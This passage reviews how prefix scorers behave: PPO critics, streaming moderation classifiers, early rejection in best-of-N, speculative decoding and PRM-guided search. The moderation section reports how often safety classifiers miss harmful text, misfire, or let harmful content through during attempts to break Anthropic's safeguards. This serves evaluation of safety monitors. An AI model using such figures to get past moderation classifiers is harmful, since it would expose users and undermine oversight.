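Like the inherited labels in PARGS, an outcome label can be wrong for a prefix in a single answer and still be right on average. If 100 answers share a prefix and 70 of them succeed, the prefix is labeled 1 in 70 cases and 0 in 30, and a forecast of 0.7 minimizes both squared error and cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues show that the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the value of the prefix. Mudgal and colleagues prove a related result for the training process, provided the base model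 wrote the answers.

The labels provide much less information about individual steps. Every step in an answer gets the same label, so the label on one answer doesn't identify where it went wrong. Finding the error requires other answers that share the early steps but end differently. If a step lowers the value from 0.70 to 0.65, distinguishing the prefixes before and after it by two standard errors would take about 700 independent answers through each. Averaging across similar prefixes reduces that number. This works well for features that recur across many answers, such as problem difficulty, but poorly for an error that occurs once.

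The correct forecast also changes during reinforcement learning, because every update changes how the policy finishes a text, but the critic's labels come from the policy before the update. If a policy learns to check its arithmetic, the chance of success from a prefix with an arithmetic error may rise from 20% to 70%, and the critic's old estimate becomes far too low.

A scorer can still be useful after such a change. Mudgal and colleagues found that their scorer improved the output of a base model it had not been trained for. A scorer's usefulness depends on whether the new policy is better at finishing some candidates than others.

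### How accurate critics are

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) tested the critics used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper estimated the true value at each step of mathematical solutions using 256 rollouts, and counted a critic's score as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that estimate. On competition problems, the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model's critic started low and climbed to 65%. The critic often gave high scores to prefixes that were almost certain to fail and low scores to ones almost certain to succeed.

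For comparison, estimates from a few fresh rollouts (nine by default) were correct 70–90% of the time. Nine rollouts can only give multiples of one ninth, none of which is within 0.05 of 0.5, so such high accuracy implies that most prefixes had values near 0 or 1. A critic can therefore do fairly well on this measure by recognising problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

The ranking test was harder for the critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of the solutions, where one might expect forecasting to be easiest. The researchers suspect that the critic can rely on memorization early on, because openings closely resemble the training data, but that later steps vary too much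 for this to work.

Yet the critics' explained variance, a common measure of fit, was 0.7 to 0.9, which would normally suggest that they were well trained. Differences between problems probably account for much of that fit. A critic could explain much of the variation in outcomes by giving every prefix for a problem the same score, equal to the policy's success rate on that problem, but those scores would give no information about which step to take.

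In their October 2026 TPPO study, Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic's score rises and falls with the estimated value within an answer. At each of five training checkpoints, they took 512 solutions and estimated the value at nine places in each from 128 rollouts. Between neighbouring places, the standard critic's score moved in the same direction as the estimate 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last.

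Some of those comparisons were nearly random. At the last checkpoint, the estimated value did not change in about half of the intervals, and the measure leaves those out. About a third of the remaining changes were smaller than their standard error, so even a perfect critic would have scored below 100%. But noise in the estimates can't push a good critic below 50%, so the standard critic was failing to track the solutions.

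Changes in the policy during training do not explain most of the failure. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained new critics on it, the standard design still reached only about 51%. A standard critic scores each prefix separately. Their alternative uses the same outcome labels but outputs one number per token, adds these up to get the log-odds of success, and converts the total to a probability. With the policy frozen, it reached 52.7%, compared with 50.7% for the standard critic trained with the same loss. When they counted only changes larger than one standard error, the scores were 53.9% and 51.1%.

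### How a weak forecast can still help

The policies trained with the new critic improved far more than one would expect from these figures. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6% accuracy, compared with 34.6% under standard PPO, and an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9%, compared with 37.5%.

One reason is that training uses the critic mainly as a baseline. In these experiments, the weight of each token's update is

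R − V(prefix)

where R is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, accurate baselines give a success a weight of 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second. This makes training less noisy, and it requires only a good estimate of how hard the problem is. Errors in the baseline don't bias the average update, as long as the baseline depends only on the prefix.

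Keeping the forecasts in range may also have helped. Wang and colleagues found that the sign of R − V matched a rollout-based reference 15 to 20 points more often with the new critic. The new critic's forecasts always fall strictly between 0 and 1, and any forecast in that range makes R − V positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. A standard critic can return 1.2 or −0.1, which can reverse the sign. Much of the improvement in signs may therefore have little to do with following individual steps. A standard critic limited to the same range and trained with cross-entropy also improved the policy, but less than the full design did, so adding up token scores seems to help too.

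The new critic's lead in tracking was also wider in the full training runs than in the frozen test. It led by 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, partly because the standard critic got worse. Small advantages like this apply to every token of every answer and can add up over hundreds of updates.

GRPO, which has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same problem, scored 35.4% and 38.5% on the same benchmarks, slightly above standard PPO. PPO's critic, which was close to chance on local changes, thus brought no visible benefit over a simple average for each problem.

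This does not make such a critic a good guide for decoding. Choosing between continuations of the same prefix depends on the differences between their scores, so a baseline for the whole problem cancels out. The near-chance result on five candidate steps is therefore more relevant to decoding.

### Classifiers that read an answer as it streams

Prefix scorers are also used for moderation. Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that runs only on the finished answer acts after the user has read the text. A streaming classifier checks each new token or sentence and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

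Some of these classifiers forecast harm, while others detect harm that is already in the text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic whose output classifier forecasts harm and, like FUDGE, learns from the final label of each answer. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues object that such labels mark openings like "The" as unsafe whenever they begin a harmful answer. Safety datasets contain a much larger share of harmful text than real traffic does, so a classifier trained on them is likely to overestimate the risk of a generic opening. If the data matched real traffic, the many harmless answers that begin with "The" would balance this out. Instead of using final labels, Kavumba and colleagues have four language models complete each prefix four times, rate the results with a safety classifier and use the average as the target.

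The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an openly released classifier that looks for the point where an answer becomes unsafe. To find that point in the training data, its developers also sampled completions from several models. They marked a token as the boundary if at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial and a judge model, told not to predict what came next, rated the text up to that token unsafe. They added the judge because a harmful request can lead to harmful completions after almost any token, including harmless ones.

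Kavumba and colleagues compared the two approaches on 813 unsafe answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. "On time" means the classifier stopped the answer by the end of that sentence. The false alarm rate comes from a separate set of harmless answers that share wording with unsafe requests. All the classifiers below have eight billion parameters.

| Training target | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
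|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary (Qwen3Guard, strict setting) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Average risk over completions | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest risk among completions | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest risk among completions | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average risk, Llama 3 8B completions only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Average risk, Qwen2.5 7B completions only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

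A forecast depends on which model finishes the text. The last two rows used the same prefixes and method but different models to write the completions, and their on-time rates differed by eight points.

These results provide little evidence about harm that begins late in an answer, because in 91% of the 813 answers the first sentence was already unsafe. A classifier that stopped every answer to a suspicious request would do extremely well on the on-time measure, and only its false alarm rate would reveal the flaw.

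That rate matters a lot when harm is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, a classifier that catches 95% of unsafe answers and stops 4.5% of harmless ones would stop about 45 harmless answers for each harmful one. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms than a test set designed to provoke them, but even a rate of 0.5% would stop about five harmless answers for each harmful one.

Longer answers are more likely to cause false alarms because the classifier has more chances to misfire. *NExT-Guard* (2026) follows the common practice of counting an answer as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a third of harmless 400-token answers would trigger the classifier. Real false alarms cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but the effect is large in practice.

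Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how classifiers trained on whole answers perform on unfinished ones. A seven-billion-parameter classifier correctly passed 93.3% of harmless answers when it read them in full, but only 63.2% when it checked every prefix. Their own streaming classifier passed 97.7%. To train it, they had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words of harmful sentences as harmful. They also trained it on the label for the whole answer and penalized disagreement between the word and answer levels.

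This classifier stops an answer only after a set number of harmful tokens. Raising that number from one to ten increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. With the setting chosen on validation data, the classifier caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. Qwen3Guard uses a lighter version of this safeguard, requiring two unsafe tokens in a row.

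Training a streaming classifier may not require labels for each token. *Kelp* (2025) reports that one trained only on labels for whole answers beat Qwen3Guard's streaming version on most of the datasets compared. This fits the earlier argument that a scorer can learn average risk from outcome labels alone, even if they provide little information about where harm begins.

Scorers are somewhat less accurate when they read only part of an answer. Qwen3Guard's streaming version scores about two points lower than its full-answer version on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Reasoning text is even harder to judge, and when answers included the model's informal working, the streaming version flagged unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

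Stopping early also saves computation. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks the text at the end of each sentence, saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer, depending on the benchmark. Anthropic's test measured how often users had already received harmful information by the time the classifier stopped the answer. This happened in 1.17% of attempts to break the safeguards. That figure describes the whole system, including a separate classifier that blocks many requests before the model writes anything, so it isn't the error rate of the prefix scorer alone.

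## Discarding candidates early: what partial scores keep and lose

Early rejection stops an answer because other answers to the same prompt look better, whereas a moderation classifier stops one because it looks harmful. Best-of-N finishes every answer and then discards all but one. If partial scores identify the likely losers early enough, a system can avoid generating most of the discarded text. Learned scores generally can't guarantee that a rejected answer would have ended badly, so the practical questions are how often early rejection loses a good answer and how much computation it saves.

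### Speculative Rejection

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, designed their method around the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU that writes many answers in parallel stores data for every token, so its memory fills up as the answers grow. A batch small enough to fit at the end leaves most of the memory empty at the start. Speculative Rejection uses that space as follows:

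1. The language model starts far more answers than the GPU could finish, for example 5,000.
2. When memory is about to run out, an ordinary reward model scores every prefix.
3. The system stops a fixed fraction of the answers, those with the lowest scores, and continues the rest in the freed memory.
4. It repeats the scoring and stopping each time memory runs short.
5. It returns the finished answer with the highest final score.

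If each check discards half the answers, 5,000 become 2,500, then 1,250. The timing of the checks depends on memory, so a check can fall in the middle of a sentence or a word.

The reward model's training doesn't determine how it scores prefixes, so the method relies on an observed correlation between partial and final scores. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks how to hack into someone's bank account. One answer begins by telling the user never to do this, and its score rose from 2.92 when partial to 8.19 when complete. Another begins to explain how hackers usually start, and its score rose from −1.88 to −0.50. The order of the two answers stayed the same.

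They also compared partial scores at 256 tokens with final scores for 1,000 answers to one prompt. The answer with the highest final score had a partial score of 2.92. Stopping every answer below that partial score would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same answer. This is an idealised case, because nobody knows the right cut-off until all 1,000 answers are complete.

For each of 100 prompts, Sun and colleagues computed two correlations between partial and final scores: Pearson's, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Kendall's, which measures how often pairs of answers keep their order. They describe both as positive. Computing the correlations separately for each prompt keeps differences between easy and hard prompts from inflating the result. Sun and colleagues also expect the correlation to vary from prompt to prompt, so a single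 rejection fraction probably discards too many candidates for some prompts and too few for others.

On one GPU, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Speculative Rejection reached a reward that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs and 1,920 to 3,840 complete answers to match. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version of the model, whose shorter answers allow fewer rounds of rejection.

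### What a correlation buys

A simple model shows how often a cut removes the best candidate. Put both scores on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that the prefix score equals ρ times the final score plus random, normally distributed noise, where ρ is the correlation. A candidate with final score z then survives a cut at threshold t with probability

P(survives) = Φ( (ρ·z − t) / √(1 − ρ²) )

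Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The threshold is 0 for keeping the top half and 1.28 for keeping the top tenth. The best of 100 candidates has an average final score of 2.51, which gives these chances of survival:

| Correlation | Keep top half | Keep top quarter | Keep top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79% | 53% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 75% | 49% |
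| 0.8 | over 99% | 99% | 89% |

A correlation of 0.5 is therefore good enough to drop the worse half of a batch but not to pick out the few best candidates. Speculative Rejection makes several cuts, and the best candidate has to survive all of them.

Losing the best candidate often lowers the final score only slightly, since the second-best of 100 averages 2.15. The saved tokens can also be used to start more answers. Suppose a system starts 1,000 answers and keeps the top tenth a quarter of the way through, when partial scores have a correlation of 0.5 with final scores. This uses as many tokens as 325 complete answers, but the best survivor averages about 3.1, compared with 2.9 for the best of 325. At a correlation of 0.3, the advantage almost disappears.

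The calculation assumes that errors in the prefix score are random. But a plain opening might lower the prefix score by one standard deviation without making the finished answer any worse. At a correlation of 0.8, an excellent answer with such an opening would survive the cut to the top tenth 32% of the time instead of 89%. If such openings are rare, they barely change the overall correlation, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

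A larger batch doesn't remove this kind of error. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about methods that rank prefixes by their probability under the language model. If the model gives higher probability to worse prefixes, pruning can permanently discard the best answer, and more sampling alone can't correct this.

### A prefix is part of the whole

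Partial scores can correlate highly with final scores just because the two cover mostly the same text. Quamar and colleagues compared partial and final scores on 50 HH-RLHF prompts for AdaSearch, their block-by-block search. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third, and Kendall's rose from 0.42 to 0.84. They conclude that partial scores strongly predict final ones, but answers in these experiments had at most four blocks of 32 tokens, so the score after the third block already covered at least three quarters of the answer.

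Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, give a formula that shows the size of this effect. Suppose each token adds an independent random amount to the score. The score after τ tokens and the final score after L tokens then share exactly τ of those amounts, and their correlation is

ρ = √(τ / L)

The formula gives 0.5 after a quarter of the answer and 0.87 after three quarters, even though the early tokens contain no information about the later ones. AdaSearch's 0.51 after the first block is close to the formula's 0.5 for an answer that runs to full length. Its later 0.97 is higher than the formula's 0.87, but some answers may already have ended by then. Real reward models don't add up independent token scores, so the formula is only a baseline.

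In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the part-whole relation holds by definition. They replaced the reward model with the average log-probability of the tokens, so the prefix score was literally a component of the final score. Speculative Rejection still worked well, with an average perplexity of 1.55 compared with 1.70 for best-of-3,840. (Perplexity is lower when the model finds the text more probable.)

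How much the objection matters depends on what makes an answer good. If an answer opens with instructions for a crime, a system can reject it immediately, because nothing written later will remove those instructions. A mathematical solution with a wrong result gets no credit for an elegant first half, so rejecting one early requires predicting whether its result will be right.

AdaSearch's main schedule samples 64 candidates for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8 for the next three, keeping only the best each time. Dropping 63 of 64 openings is less risky than the 0.51 correlation between partial and final scores suggests, because the system then samples new continuations of the opening it keeps. If every block added an independent amount to the score with the same spread, the final output would score about 3.8 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.0 for best-of-30, which generates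 the same number of tokens.

In that simple model, 30 candidates for every block would do better still, at 4.1. Yet on HH-RLHF, schedules that favoured the early blocks beat the even schedule for six of eight language models, by up to five percentage points. Quamar and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the scores, which fell by about 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth. Openings may really decide how good these answers are, but the same pattern would appear if the reward model gave openings too much weight.

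### One judge scoring twice

In all these correlations, the same model gives both the early and the final score, so agreement between the two scores shows that the model is consistent, but not that it is correct.

Sun and colleagues partly answer this objection by having GPT-4-Turbo compare the finished answers with those from best-of-120. The reward model ArmoRM had made the selections. The figures are win rates, so 50% means no improvement.

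| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative Rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

GPT-4-Turbo, the second judge, also preferred the answers that survived. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the win rates for Speculative Rejection were even higher after a correction for length. But the test used about 100 prompts per model, which gives a standard error of up to five points, so the result for the instruction-tuned model is compatible with no improvement. GPT-4-Turbo may also favor some of the same features as the reward model. The test left out the answers that the system stopped, so it can't show whether any of them would have been better.

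In the middle column, Speculative Rejection beat best-of-3,840 by 14 points, which is odd for a method meant to approximate best-of-N with less compute. Perhaps the early checks favoured a different kind of answer. The two methods also ran on different generation software, which may explain part of the gap.

An outside judge can have its own biases. Quamar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare solutions to school mathematics problems and told it to strongly prefer longer, more detailed answers when both were correct, so the win rates partly measure length. Checking the final answer against a known solution avoids this bias.

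### Rejection in the middle of a step

Cheshmi and colleagues ran that kind of check by modifying a search in which a language model writes several candidates for the next reasoning step and a process reward model scores each one when the step is complete. In their version, the reward model scores each candidate after only 32, 64 or 128 tokens. The system then completes the top-scoring quarter and branches each into four new candidates.

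The correlation between the partial score and the completed step's score was about 0.78 at 32 tokens and above 0.9 at 64. In another measurement, taken halfway through a step, the partial score explained 63% of the variance in the completed step's score for one scorer and 72% for another, equivalent to correlations of 0.79 and 0.85. Both are higher than the 0.71 given by the part-whole formula, so the partial scores may to some extent predict the quality of the rest of the step. But they were tested only against the same scorer's score at the end of the step, which can be far from the end of the solution.

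Cheshmi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the risk of dropping the best of N candidates:

P(best candidate dropped) ≤ (N − 1) · exp( −Δ² / 4σ² )

Δ is the gap between the best candidate's expected partial score and the next highest, and σ measures the noise. The proof assumes that the candidate with the best final score also has the highest expected partial score. This excludes answers that start weakly but finish best, which early rejection is most likely to lose. The paper lists creative writing and code that requires backtracking as cases where the method may fail.

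The paper claims large savings in computation with no loss of accuracy, but its detailed results are mixed. These are for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with two models of about three billion parameters:

| Tokens before rejection | Llama, 4 candidates | Llama, 64 | Qwen, 4 | Qwen, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early rejection | 46.2% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 58.8% |
| 32 | 39.6% | 47.2% | 45.9% | 55.6% |
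| 64 | 42.0% | 51.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| 128 | 45.5% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 66.1% |

Rejecting candidates after 32 tokens lowered accuracy in every column, despite the correlation of 0.78. The survival formula helps explain why. With four candidates, the system keeps only one, and the best candidate averages just 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so it survives the cut roughly 60% of the time. With 64 candidates, the system keeps 16, and the best one survives about 97% of the time. Consistent with this, the losses for Llama were smaller with 64 candidates.

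The Qwen model gained from later rejection. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that it writes long, exploratory solutions, so dropping weak ones makes room for better ones. Chance may also play a part. On another test, SAT-MATH, Llama with four candidates and a smaller scorer got 38.5% when the system rejected candidates after 64 tokens but only 32.2% after 128, although a longer prefix should be more informative.

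### Regenerating instead of rejecting

Some rejected answers begin well and then go wrong. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (Pu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to save the good part. It ranks the candidates by reward, keeps the top half and discards roughly the bottom 30%. For the rest, it looks for the first checkpoint after which the score drops, keeps the text up to that point and rewrites what follows with more randomness. It then compares the rewritten answers with the others again.

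Pu and colleagues report that regeneration beats Speculative Rejection when few tokens are available and matches best-of-N with fewer tokens. They also compared regeneration directly with rejection on 50 MATH500 problems, starting both from identical drafts. With 30 candidates per problem, regeneration found the higher-scoring answer 52% of the time and rejection 24%, with ties in the rest. With ten candidates, the figures were 46% and 18%. However, regeneration writes extra text, and the comparison judges answers by their reward-model scores.

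The effect on correctness looks much smaller. In another experiment, Pu and colleagues varied the thresholds, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and ten candidates. With the standard thresholds, the model solved 54.4% of the problems and used 2,166 output tokens on average. With thresholds that left no middle group, and so no answers to regenerate, it solved 54.0% with 1,973 tokens. Regeneration therefore used 10% more tokens and added 0.4 points of accuracy, a difference well within chance. With thresholds that led to more regeneration, the model solved 52.7%.

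Pu and colleagues warn that regeneration gives a reward model's biases more influence than selection does. Best-of-N can only choose among answers the generating model would have written anyway, while regeneration keeps rewriting answers towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including a particular length, style or degree of assertiveness.

### Speculative decoding with and without a score

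Speculative Rejection shares part of its name with speculative decoding, a different technique. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large target model checks them all in parallel, which is faster than writing them one by one. The check does not assess quality. It accepts a token with probability

min( 1, P_target / P_draft )

and otherwise draws a replacement from the tokens to which the target model gives more probability than the draft model does.

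Suppose the draft model outputs "Yes" with probability 0.8 and "No" with probability 0.2, while the target model's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The check always accepts "No" and accepts "Yes" with probability 0.75. "Yes" then appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Every rejected "Yes" becomes a "No", which raises the probability of "No" to 0.4. The output has exactly the target model's distribution, so it is wrong as often as the target model is.

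*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives up ordinary speculative decoding's guarantee that outputs follow the target model's distribution. The draft model writes a whole reasoning step, and a process reward model scores it. If the score reaches a threshold, the step stays. Otherwise, the target model writes a new one. The paper proves that, for a given limit on how often the target model is used, a fixed cut-off at each point yields the highest expected reward. The reward in that proof is the process reward model's own score, so a wrong step with a high score still stays in the answer. In the experiments, the method needed up to 4.4 times less computation than the target model alone, and its average accuracy was up to 3.5 points higher than that of ordinary speculative decoding.

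A low score for the draft doesn't mean the target model will do better. Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrage*, found that when the target model rewrote 70% of the steps, about 40% of all steps were rewrites that scored no higher than the draft. So more than half of the rewrites were wasted, at least by the scorer's measure. Sometimes the scorer had underrated a correct draft, and sometimes both models made the same mistake. Maheswaran and colleagues instead trained a small model to predict whether the target model's step would beat the draft. This reduced waiting time by up to about half at the same accuracy.

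More recent systems also vary how drafts are scored. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) replaces the reward model with signals from inside the language models, such as their confidence. *Vanguard* (2026) describes systems in which the target model grades every draft, and others in which the draft model assesses itself, for example by answering a check question. Self-assessment takes little compute, but a model that has high confidence in a wrong draft may accept it.

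## Step-by-step search: how scoring errors grow

Early rejection usually cuts candidates a few times over the length of an answer. Step-by-step search cuts them after every reasoning step, so a 20-step solution has to pass 20 cuts.

### How the search works

Beam search, the simplest method, carries a fixed number of partial solutions forward. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a version with these steps:

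1. The language model writes K possible first steps, for example 64.
2. A scorer rates each one, and the system keeps the best b, for example 8.
3. The model writes K/b next steps for each survivor, which brings the total back to 64.
4. The system repeats the scoring and cutting until the b survivors are complete.

With b = 1, the search is greedy and keeps one step at a time. If the partial solutions it keeps never branch, the method becomes best-of-N, where the scorer only chooses among finished solutions.

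Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can also return to earlier points. It picks a promising prefix in the tree built so far, adds new steps, has the model finish the solution from there, and scores the result. It uses that score to update the estimate for every prefix along the path.

Guided search can bring large gains. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PRM-guided search was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports typical gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding for MCTS in mathematics and programming. It adds that search works best when the final answer can be reliably checked. But greedy decoding generates only one answer, so these gains partly reflect the extra computation. A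 harder test is whether guided search beats simply generating more answers.

### "No mistakes so far" and "this will end correctly"

Yu and colleagues guided their searches with two kinds of scorer. An outcome-supervised value model (OVM) learns from final outcomes, as FUDGE's scorers do, to estimate the probability that the finished solution will be right. A PRM predicts whether the steps are correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines the PRM's target strictly, calling a prefix correct if it contains no logical error.

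On a hard problem, all 64 candidates for the first step may be free of errors, though only two lead to a correct answer. A perfect error detector would give all 64 the same score, so the search would have to choose at random. The detector would also give a lower score to a prefix with a single error, even if the model would probably correct it.

PRM scores can also be read as forecasts of success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines them that way, which gives the PRM the same target as the OVM. The PRMs in Yu and colleagues' experiments were trained on Math-Shepherd, a dataset that labels steps using rollouts, so they too were partly forecasting success. Yu and colleagues found those labels noisy and sometimes missing, which may be why their PRMs did worse than their OVMs.

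Even whether a step is correct can be hard to judge before seeing the steps that follow. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, tested how well a model finds the first error in a solution. Without the later steps, it found the right one in 49.2% of cases, picked the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in the rest. Showing it the later steps reduced the wrong picks to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalizing detours that turned out to be useful. During a search the later steps don't exist yet, so their scorer can judge each candidate only after the language model completes it.

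### Small budgets and large ones

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K (school problems) and MATH. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The table shows the difference in coverage between beam search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH, in percentage points. Level 5 problems are the hardest, and the training data for the last column excluded them.

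| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| OVM | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search was ahead with one finished solution but behind with 32, and it generally fell furthest behind on the harder problems, where guidance should matter most. The comparison matches the number of finished solutions but not the amount of text, and search generated eight candidates for every step it kept. Part of its early lead came from this extra computation, and even with it, search fell behind at 32.

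Yu and colleagues examined failed OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates. They ran 4 rollouts from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a candidate valid if at least one rollout reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failures, the search generated at least one valid candidate at some step but discarded all the valid ones. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to the scorer.

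But some of these selection failures would have happened even with a perfect scorer. Suppose each of 64 candidates has the same 0.5% chance of success. With 16 rollouts each, at least one candidate will almost certainly count as valid, but any choice of eight will miss all the valid ones about half the time. The test would then record a selection failure even though no candidate was better than another.

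Another likely cause is that the survivors of a beam search resemble each other. If 32 finished solutions share their first ten steps, they also share any mistake in those steps, while 32 independent solutions are separate attempts. One of Yu and colleagues' remedies fits this explanation. They drew the survivors at random, favoring candidates with higher scores, and the search kept a valid candidate up to 11.8 points more often. On MATH, the weakest preference for high scores worked best. It made a candidate with a score of 1 only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0, so the choice of eight was nearly random, but it kept a valid candidate more often than taking the top eight did.

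The scores still have some value, since the same scorers put search ahead when it had to produce a single solution. They seem good enough to favour one promising approach, but the top eight candidates are often variations on the same approach that succeed or fail together.

### Guided search against best-of-N

Coverage is the right measure when something like a proof checker can pick out the correct solution, but most users need a single answer. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested the single-answer case on 23 mathematics datasets, using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model and the PRM released with it.

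| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, two versions | 71.8%, 71.9% | 202, 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Beam search used about two and a half times as many tokens as best-of-8, and MCTS eleven times as many, with no gain in average accuracy. The differences in accuracy between the three methods were not statistically significant. At least one of the eight complete solutions was right on 79.8% of problems, so the PRM also missed many correct solutions that were already finished.

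The greedy results are the clearest evidence against the step scores. Choosing from 20 candidate steps instead of 6 more than tripled the compute and slightly lowered accuracy. If the PRM ranked steps by their value, accuracy should have risen.

The average for MCTS depends heavily on one dataset, MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions), where MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Over the other 22 datasets, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. Cinquin and colleagues' MCTS used the PRM only on finished solutions, so it avoided the unreliable step scores but had to complete a solution every time it explored a prefix.

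Best-first search did far worse than every other method, reaching a finished solution only about half the time. It always extends the highest-scoring prefix in the whole tree, whatever its length. A likely reason for the poor result is that scores of prefixes with different lengths are not comparable. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) measured such a mismatch with a scorer for coding agents, scoring one run for each of 500 programming tasks every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although these were the same runs with the same outcomes. A search using those scores would favour long prefixes over short ones regardless of quality. If scores instead fell as the text grew, the search would keep returning to short prefixes.

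Search can still find outputs with high scores. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports consistently higher rewards than best-of-N for the same computation, using a search that estimates how good the best completions of each prefix could be. But higher scores help only to the extent that the reward model is accurate, and the paper leaves the errors of imperfect reward models to future work.

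### Why the luckiest error wins

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes what happens when a search keeps choosing the highest of many noisy scores. As noted for FaRMA, the highest score tends to be an overestimate even if the errors average zero, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Among 63 normally distributed errors, the largest is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above zero.

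Suppose one viable prefix is truly better than each of its rivals by three standard deviations of the scoring noise. A single rival would outscore it about 2% of the time, but with 63 rivals, at least one would do so about 27% of the time. The scorer is equally accurate in both cases, but more rivals create more chances for a large error.

Joo and Klabjan prove a lower bound on this risk for one step of a greedy search:

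P(search picks a non-viable prefix) ≥ Φ(a)ⁿ · [ 1 − Φ(a + g)ᵐ ]

There are n viable and m non-viable candidates, and g is the largest lead of any viable candidate over any non-viable one, in standard deviations of the noise. Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate has an error above a, and the second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate has an error above a + g. If both happen, a non-viable candidate scores highest. The bound holds for every a, so we can choose the a that maximizes it. In the example, this gives about 12.5%, less than half the actual risk.

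A wider beam helps because the search then drops the viable prefix only if several rivals outrank it. If the search keeps four of the 64 candidates, it loses the viable one about 8% of the time instead of 27%. But small risks add up over many steps. A search with a 2% risk of error at each step has a 45% chance of at least one error in 30 steps.

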